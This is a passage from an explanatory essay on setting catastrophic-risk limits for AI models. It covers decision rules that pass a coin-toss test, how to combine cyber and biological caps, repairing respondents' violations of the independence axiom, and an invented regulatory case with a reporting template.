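A cap on expected harm passes the coin-toss test because the expected harm of a toss is the average of the two systems' expected harms. If both are above the cap, so is their average. Systems A and B each have 0.015 expected deaths a year, so the toss does too, and all three exceed a cap of 0.01. A cap on expected disutility, which weights each outcome by how bad it is on a utility scale, passes for the same reason. A single probability cap also passes, since it is a cap on expected disutility that counts every accident above the cutoff as 1 and everything else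 as 0.

| Rule | Coin-toss test | Fairness | Simplicity | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability cap | Passes | Gives no extra protection against accidents far above the cutoff | Very simple | One probability to check |
| Several probability caps | Fails | Can protect particular groups or guard against particular harms | Simple to state | Separate teams can check each cap |
| Cap on expected harm | Passes | Ignores who suffers the harm | Needs a common unit of harm | Needs the probability and size of every serious outcome |
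| Cap on expected disutility | Passes | Can give more weight to huge or unfairly distributed harms | Needs an agreed utility scale | Needs the same estimates, and a check on the utilities |

These verdicts apply to yes-or-no decisions about systems with equal benefits. If benefits differ and the regulator picks the most beneficial system under the cap, every rule in the table can lead to Blau's problem. To avoid it, she has to weigh benefits against harms in each case, as she would when calculating a break-even probability.

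She can also repair a set of caps without building a full utility scale. For each cap, she divides the system's risk by the limit, then requires the fractions to add up to no more than 1. System A scores 1.5, system B scores 0.015 + 1.5 = 1.515, and the toss scores about 1.508, so all three fail. The repaired rule caps expected disutility, with an accident that kills 1,000 people counting 101 times as much as one that kills 10. It is stricter than the original, because a system at 60% of both limits now fails.

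### Cyber and biological limits for one model

Separate limits for cyber and biological misuse have the same structure as the two limits on deaths. In an invented example, a model may add at most a 1% yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion, and at most a 0.01% yearly chance of a major biological attack. A model at 90% of both limits passes, while a model at 110% of the cyber limit that adds no biological risk fails. If reaching one limit is as bad as reaching the other, the model that passes is over 60% more dangerous.

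Adding the fractions would fix this, giving scores of 1.8 and 1.1. But the sum treats a 1% chance of the cyberattack as being as bad as a 0.01% chance of the biological attack, which implies that the biological attack is 100 times as bad. The people whose values count would have to agree with that ratio, and the analyst could test it with the trade-off questions described earlier. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the limits separate and halve each one. Any model that passed would then have fractions of the original limits that sum to at most 1, and the cyber and biological teams could continue to work independently. But she would also reject some models that the sum allows, such as one at 80% of the original cyber limit with no biological risk.

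Neither repair is possible yet for the limits that Anterola and colleagues propose, because they measure harm in different units in each domain and still have no biological figure. Their limit for AI systems that automate AI research is based on how fast AI progresses, not on expected harm, so it couldn't be added to the others even if those shared a unit. Until the numbers are comparable, a regulator can at least require both the cyber and biological tests before applying either limit, so that a developer gains nothing by not knowing which limit its model exceeds.

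The regulator should also define the risk categories herself. A developer that split cyber risk into attacks on banks and attacks on hospitals, with a 1% cap on each, would allow itself almost twice the total risk it would have under a single 1% cap. Norwegian petroleum regulations make operators responsible for setting their own risk acceptance criteria. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) questions this practice. HSE prevents similar splitting by assessing all the chemical units that one company controls at a site as a single activity. An AI regulator would need an equivalent rule for a developer that releases several versions of the same model.

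## From failed checks to a reported threshold

A regulator with a coherent decision rule still needs a limit to put into it, but a panel member who fails the independence tests has given her several, which sometimes differ by a factor of twenty. The analyst can respond in four ways.

| Response | When to use it | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Show the respondent the conflict and let her revise | Her answers differ by more than noise can explain | One limit, if she settles on one |
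| Correct her answers with a model of the distortion | She agrees that the limits should match but can't say where, and the model predicts her answers to new questions | One limit, with a margin of error |
| Report the range | The conflict remains and no model fits | A lowest and a highest limit |
| Accept that she rejects independence | She understands the conflict and defends both answers | A separate limit for each situation |

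He should usually begin with revision, because what she does when she sees the conflict helps him choose among the other three.

### Showing people the conflict

The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed a version of expected utility theory, made the usual choices when Allais presented the paradox to him in Paris in 1952. After thinking it over, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

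In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's, showed each person an argument for the opposite behaviour, and asked again. Few people changed their choices, and violations remained the most common pattern. When researchers later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments, 60 violated independence before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards. But 32 of the original 60 violators had switched to satisfying independence, while 33 of the 87 who had satisfied it switched to violating it after reading Allais's argument.

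In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, whether they wanted each of several rules to choose between gambles for them or preferred to choose themselves. One of the rules was the independence axiom, which the researchers explained with coloured circles in place of gambles. Of the participants, 83% wanted this rule, but three-quarters of those who did then violated it at least once in their own choices.

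The researchers next showed each participant the rule beside the choices that broke it. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In the 96 violations of independence, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 34% of cases, dropped the rule in 16% and did nothing in 47%. An analyst should therefore expect many panel members to leave such conflicts unresolved.

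In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) got people to make choices more consistent with expected utility theory. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They split the independence axiom into six simpler principles, such as the principle that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the probabilities multiplied out. When two answers conflicted, the students saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense to answer the same way or differently. Among the 237 students who took part in a second session a few weeks later, the inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

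The one exception was the principle that what might have happened instead is irrelevant, which the students still didn't accept after several rounds. Revision also had no systematic effect on how cautious they were on average, although the estimates were noisy.

These students may have revised more than Nielsen and Rehbeck's because the principles were simpler. A panel's analyst could use the same approach, first checking that a respondent accepts multiplying chances and only then asking whether a branch she can't affect should change her limit.

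### Whether people revise to please the experimenter

An expert who points out a conflict may seem to want a particular answer. To test for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule. Under the reverse of independence, a person who prefers A to B chooses the mixture containing B over the one containing A. Only 14% wanted to follow this reversed rule, so people weren't just agreeing to whatever rule they saw.

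The revisions are less reassuring, because people sometimes seem to change their choices to match a rule they have endorsed, whether or not it makes sense. In an online version with 500 people, 75% chose independence and 25% chose its reverse, an absurd rule. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of the violations of independence, and equally often in violations of the reverse. Those who chose the reverse may, however, have been less attentive than the others.

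More reflective people didn't favour the axiom either. Participants with above-average scores on a test of whether people look past a tempting wrong answer changed their choices in 27% of violations and dropped the rule in 30%. Among those with below-average scores, the figures were 36% and 17%.

In a different check, Benjamin and colleagues gave students the chance, about half the time, to change answers that already agreed. Students did so in only 1.9% of these cases, compared with 46.0% when the answers conflicted. So people don't change their answers every time someone invites them to. But a student who wanted to look consistent would also have left matching answers alone, so this check can't rule out pressure to be consistent.

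*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes a modified version of the Nielsen and Rehbeck experiment and concludes that concerns about bias in the original were justified. It covers four axioms, including branch independence, which Allais's common consequence test checks. Across the four, nearly 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional.

An analyst shouldn't treat a revision as proof that the first answer was a mistake. He can reduce the pressure to revise by giving every respondent an argument for each side, offering "keep both answers" as a normal option, and asking again on another day. He also has to avoid suggesting which answer is wrong. Independence requires a respondent's two limits to match, but she could satisfy it by raising 0.4% to 8% or by lowering 8% to 0.4%. The analyst would be making that choice for her if he called one limit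 "your answer" and the other "the inconsistency".

### Correcting the answers

Some respondents agree that their limits should match but can't say what the common limit should be. The analyst can then try to work out which utilities would have produced their answers. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed the best-known correction of this kind in 2001. They assume that a person wants expected utility to guide the decision but answers the questions in the way prospect theory describes.

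Suppose a respondent names a 0.4% chance of catastrophe in the sure-option question. The first step is to write down what that answer means under prospect theory. With the status quo S as her reference point, and utilities of 0 for the catastrophe C and 1 for the good deployment G, she finds the options equally good when

w⁺(1 − p)[1 − u(S)] = λw⁻(p)u(S),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are her weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is her loss-aversion factor. The analyst then solves for the utility:

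u(S) = w⁺(1 − p) / [w⁺(1 − p) + λw⁻(p)].

Next he puts in her answer and Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters. These give w⁺(0.996) ≈ 0.947, w⁻(0.004) ≈ 0.0215 and λ = 2.25, so u(S) is about 0.951. Finally, he drops the weights and the loss aversion and calculates the break-even probability under expected utility as 1 − 0.951, or 4.9%.

The correction has made the limit twelve times as high without any new answer from the respondent, so the analyst needs evidence that it applies to her. One test is to correct a second answer and check whether the two corrected limits agree. Suppose she said 8% in the diluted question, in which her decision takes effect with probability 0.5 and catastrophe follows otherwise.

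| How she sees the outcomes | Corrected limit from 0.4% | Corrected limit from 8% |
|---|---|---|
| As gains over the catastrophe in both questions | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Catastrophe as a loss from S in both questions | 4.9% | 12.4% |
| Catastrophe as a loss in the first question only | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The middle row fails the test. The other two both support a limit near 5%, so the analyst doesn't have to decide between them.

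The analyst has to decide whether loss aversion is an error. Someone might reasonably hold that destroying what people already have is worse than failing to give them an equal benefit. If the analyst removes only the probability weights and keeps the loss-aversion factor of 2.25, the 4.9% limit becomes 2.2%.

Using average weights to correct individual answers is a bigger danger. A respondent who doesn't distort probabilities and wants a limit of 0.4% would also have her answer "corrected" to about 5%, more than ten times the risk she will accept. The table shows how the correction depends on γ, the parameter of the weighting function, when all outcomes count as gains. A value of 1 means no distortion, and lower values mean more distortion.

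| Her γ | Corrected limit if she says 0.4% with a sure option | Answer she should then give to the diluted question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.61 (the median) | 5.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 24% |

The analyst can use this table in reverse to find the values of the two unknowns, γ and u(S), that fit her two answers. Answers of 0.4% and 8% give a γ of about 0.62 and a limit of 4.9%. But two values can always be made to fit two answers, so he also has to predict her answer to a third question before she gives it.

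The certainty-equivalent method of Abdellaoui and colleagues also fits each person separately. Its questions don't build on earlier answers, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into later ones. When the outcomes are hard to grade, though, an analyst may have to settle for a few diluted questions.

If the corrected answers disagree, he should stop correcting them and report the range, along with the question that produced each end. The range is often enough to make a decision. For example, if the limits run from 0.4% to 8%, the regulator can approve a model with a 0.1% risk and reject one with a 20% risk without knowing which limit is right.

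### Whether reason requires independence

Correcting for probability weights makes sense only if the weights are errors. Allais denied that they are. He thought a prudent person could reasonably care about the spread of good and bad outcomes as well as their average utility. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, argues that the two sides also disagreed about what an axiom is. Allais took each axiom to be a factual claim that observations could refute, while Savage treated axioms as more general characterisations. More experiments were therefore unlikely to settle the argument.

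The philosopher Lara Buchak has made Allais's position precise. Her risk-weighted theory uses the same formula as rank-dependent utility, but she offers it as an account of rational choice. The weighting function represents how much a person cares about improving her best prospects compared with protecting herself against the worst. On this view, a respondent who says 0.4% in one situation and 8% in another may be reporting both limits correctly, and correcting them would leave out part of what the respondent values.

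*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives an example that makes the view attractive. One coin toss wins 10 units of utility or loses 1, and another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Expected utility ranks them equally because each averages 4.5, but most people would see a large difference. A defender of expected utility can reply that the utilities already include everything the person cares about, so a loss that frightens her more should have a lower utility to begin with. That reply is harder to accept when the analyst obtained the utilities by removing her caution.

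As Helzner describes it, the philosopher Isaac Levi explained Allais's choices without giving up independence by dropping the assumption that a person can compare any two options. Suppose a respondent can't decide whether the status quo has a utility of 0.92 or 0.996. Deploying is better on both utilities if the risk is below 0.4%, and holding back is better on both if the risk is above 8%. In between, either choice is permissible, although she doesn't consider them equally good.

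She might decide such cases by comparing the worst possible outcomes. She would then hold back in the sure-option question, because doing so rules out the catastrophe. In the diluted question, catastrophe is possible either way, so this comparison doesn't favor holding back and she may deploy. Her choices look like a violation of independence, but they show only how she acts when her values don't determine which option is better. An analyst can check for this by letting respondents answer "I can't say which is better" at each level of risk.

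### Outcomes that include what might have been

A fourth position is to keep the axioms and change what counts as an outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) lets utility depend on both what happened and what would have happened under the other option. A doctor can then treat a death she caused with an experimental drug as worse than a death she failed to prevent.

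They apply this to Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. If someone takes the gamble and gets nothing, she knows that she gave up a certain 3,000. Writing y for the amount she gets and z for the amount the other option would have paid, the utility is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)).

Here λ sets the strength of regret, and utility falls steeply when y is far below z. For some values of λ, including 0.003, this produces the usual pair of answers.

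Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when the outcomes include the alternatives, though an observer who records only what happened can still see violations. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil showed that a utility of this kind can favour a version of Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death over one with a 1 in 7 chance. Koch and colleagues reply that a utility function can be absurd in one setting and reasonable in another. That is fair, but the regulator still has to decide whether the function is reasonable in her setting.

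Benjamin and colleagues' exception gives the proposal some support, since the students refused to treat what might have happened as irrelevant. In a threshold question, suppose a catastrophe that holding back would have prevented is worse by h than one that would have happened anyway. The limit becomes

p* = (1 − u(S)) / (1 + h).

With u(S) = 0.95 and h = 1, the limit falls from 5% to 2.5%. This limit stays the same in the diluted question, provided the respondent understands that the unrelated catastrophe would strike whichever option she chose. A one-stage wording omits that fact, so the analyst should state it before concluding that she violates independence.

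### The argument from repeated choices

The main argument for independence concerns choices made one after another. Suppose a respondent has limits of 0.4% and 8%, and a model has a 2% risk. There is an even chance that an unrelated catastrophe will happen first. She initially plans to hold the model back.

Before anyone knows whether the unrelated catastrophe will happen, she prefers to deploy, because 2% is below 8%, so she pays a small fee to change the plan. If the catastrophe happens, she has wasted the fee. If it doesn't, holding back now guarantees the status quo, and 2% is above 0.4%, so she pays a second fee to return to her original plan and has gained nothing from either payment.

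The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* sets out this kind of argument and its limits. A person who rejects independence can still rank every option consistently. She could also avoid the loss by sticking to her first plan, or by foreseeing her change of mind and refusing to pay the first fee.

Both escapes are harder for a regulator. Officials change, new evidence arrives every month, and a developer can choose when to apply. A developer that expected a 0.4% limit once the outside danger had passed would apply while that danger was still unresolved and get the 8% limit. A statute could bind the regulator to her first decision, but she would then have to let a model go ahead even after she and the public had come to oppose it.

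### Limits set on behalf of others

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI system that acts for someone. A proxy, such as a personal assistant, should copy its user's attitude to risk. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool should instead set or tightly constrain the tool's attitude to risk to bring about good outcomes. A regulator who sees herself as the public's proxy would leave the panel's answers uncorrected, while one who sees her rule as a tool for good outcomes would have more reason to correct them.

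The comparison with a proxy is imperfect because people can't opt out of a catastrophe the way a client can dismiss an adviser who takes too many risks, and because members of the public differ in their attitudes to risk. Buchak has argued that someone choosing for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless she knows that person's own. Applying this rule to a whole population would favour a limit near the strict end of the panel's answers.

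Levi's theory gives the regulator no verdict between 0.4% and 8%, so she needs a further rule for undecided cases and should publish it beforehand. If the panel accepts the reasoning of Koch and colleagues, she has to ask directly how much worse a catastrophe is when her own approval caused it. The argument from repeated choices supports a single limit that stays the same when background risks change.

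Developers can exploit shifting limits, which is a strong reason to make the public rule satisfy independence, but it doesn't justify pretending that respondents' preferences satisfy it. A corrected limit seems acceptable when the respondent has seen the conflict and wants one limit for all cases. If she defends her separate limits, the regulator may still overrule her to keep the rule stable, but the report should disclose that it did.

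### An invented case from start to finish

A developer wants to release a model that would speed up drug discovery but could help someone cause an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The regulator considers the first two years after release. Greta, a member of the citizens' panel, sets the limit on acceptable risk, and Hugo, a specialist in biosecurity, estimates the risk. A real panel would have many people in each role.

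The analyst writes down the outcomes, the period and the tolerances. He then asks Greta the sure-option question five times, with other questions in between. Her answers are 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.4% and 0.5%. In the diluted question, catastrophe follows half the time whatever she decides, and her answers are 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 10%. The medians are 0.4% and 8%, a factor of 20 apart, and the two sets don't overlap. When the status quo replaces catastrophe in that half of cases, her median is 0.2%. She fails both independence tests by far more than noise could explain.

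The analyst shows Greta the two limits, with a short argument for each side. She says that the unrelated catastrophe shouldn't affect her limit, but she can't decide which answer to change. A week later she says the same. Because she accepts independence and hasn't found a consistent answer, he tries a correction.

Her medians of 0.4% and 8% fit a γ of 0.62 and a limit of 4.9%. This model predicts limits of 9.5% if her decision takes effect with probability 0.25 and 3.2% if it takes effect with probability 0.9, and she answers 10% and 3.5%. It also predicts the 0.2% she gave when the status quo continued. As a separate check that doesn't rely on a weighting function, the analyst builds a trade-off sequence from death tolls. The sequence puts the good deployment one step above the status quo and the outbreak 16 steps below it, so the limit is 1/17, or 5.9%. He reports about 5%. If he holds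 γ fixed, her lowest and highest answers to the sure-option question would change the limit to 4.1% or 5.6%.

Hugo directly estimates a 3% chance of an outbreak and a 97% chance of no outbreak. He then estimates the steps: a 60% chance that someone tries, a 50% chance that the model gives them working help, a 40% chance that they release a pathogen, and a 50% chance that containment fails. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he can multiply them to get the chance of an outbreak. The product is 6%, which contradicts his direct estimate. After reviewing the conflict, he can't say which figure is wrong.

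Treating 3% and 6% as two estimates of the same risk and taking their geometric mean gives 4.2%. Spreading the gap between them evenly over all five answers on a logarithmic scale gives 3.4%. The regulator can't learn from either repair whether Hugo forgot a danger in his direct estimate or exaggerated the steps.

| Limit | Risk of 3% (direct) | Risk of 4.2% (repaired) | Risk of 6% (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
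| 0.4%, her raw answer | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| 2.2%, corrected with the median parameters but keeping loss aversion | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| 3.5%, her own answer with a 10% background risk | Deploy | Hold back | Hold back |
| 5%, corrected | Deploy | Deploy | Hold back |
| 8%, diluted question | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |

On Levi's account, every estimate in the table falls in the range where Greta's values don't determine a verdict. On Buchak's account, which row applies depends on the actual background risk. The limit is 0.4% if there is no background risk, and 3.5% if a rival's model already carries a 10% chance of the same outbreak. In that case, the verdict depends on which of Hugo's numbers the regulator believes.

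The regulator had announced beforehand that she would use the corrected limit if the respondent endorsed independence and the correction passed its tests. She also said she would approve a model only if every unresolved estimate was below the limit. The 6% estimate isn't, so she holds the model back and asks two other specialists to examine Hugo's steps. Her decision will change if they lower the product to 3%.

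### A template for the report

The report should begin with the harm, the period, the exact questions, who answered them and who paid those people. It should then list every check, including those that the respondents passed. Filled in for this case, the main table looks like this:

| Check | Tolerance set beforehand | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sure-option question | Highest answer at most twice the lowest | 0.3% to 0.5%: pass | Use the median, 0.4% |
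| Repeated diluted question | Highest answer at most twice the lowest | 6% to 10%: pass | Use the median, 8% |
| Common ratio | Medians within a factor of 2 | 0.4% and 8%: fail | Show the conflict |
| Common consequence | Medians within a factor of 2 | 0.2% and 8%: fail | Show the conflict |
| Revision, with arguments for both sides | Same decision a week later | Endorses independence, keeps both answers | Try a correction |
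| Correction predicts new answers | Within a factor of 1.25 | 9.5% and 10%; 3.2% and 3.5%: pass | Report 4.9% as about 5% |
| Trade-off sequence | Within a factor of 1.5 of the corrected limit | 5.9% and 4.9%: pass | Keep 5% |
| Event and complement | Implied risks within a factor of 1.25 | 3% and 3%: pass | None |
| Chain of steps | Product no higher than the direct estimate | 6% and 3%: fail | Report both, seek a review |
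| Decision rule | Passes the coin-toss test | One probability cap: pass | None |
| Verdict | Same for every unresolved estimate | Deploy at 3%, hold back at 6%: fail | Hold back until the review |

The report should also include the verdict table, with a sentence on who chose the row and why. For a full panel, the analyst should add the share of members whose limit is above each risk estimate, before and after their answers are corrected. If 30% of members would accept a 3% risk before correction and 65% would after it, the correction has created the majority, and the public should be able to see that.
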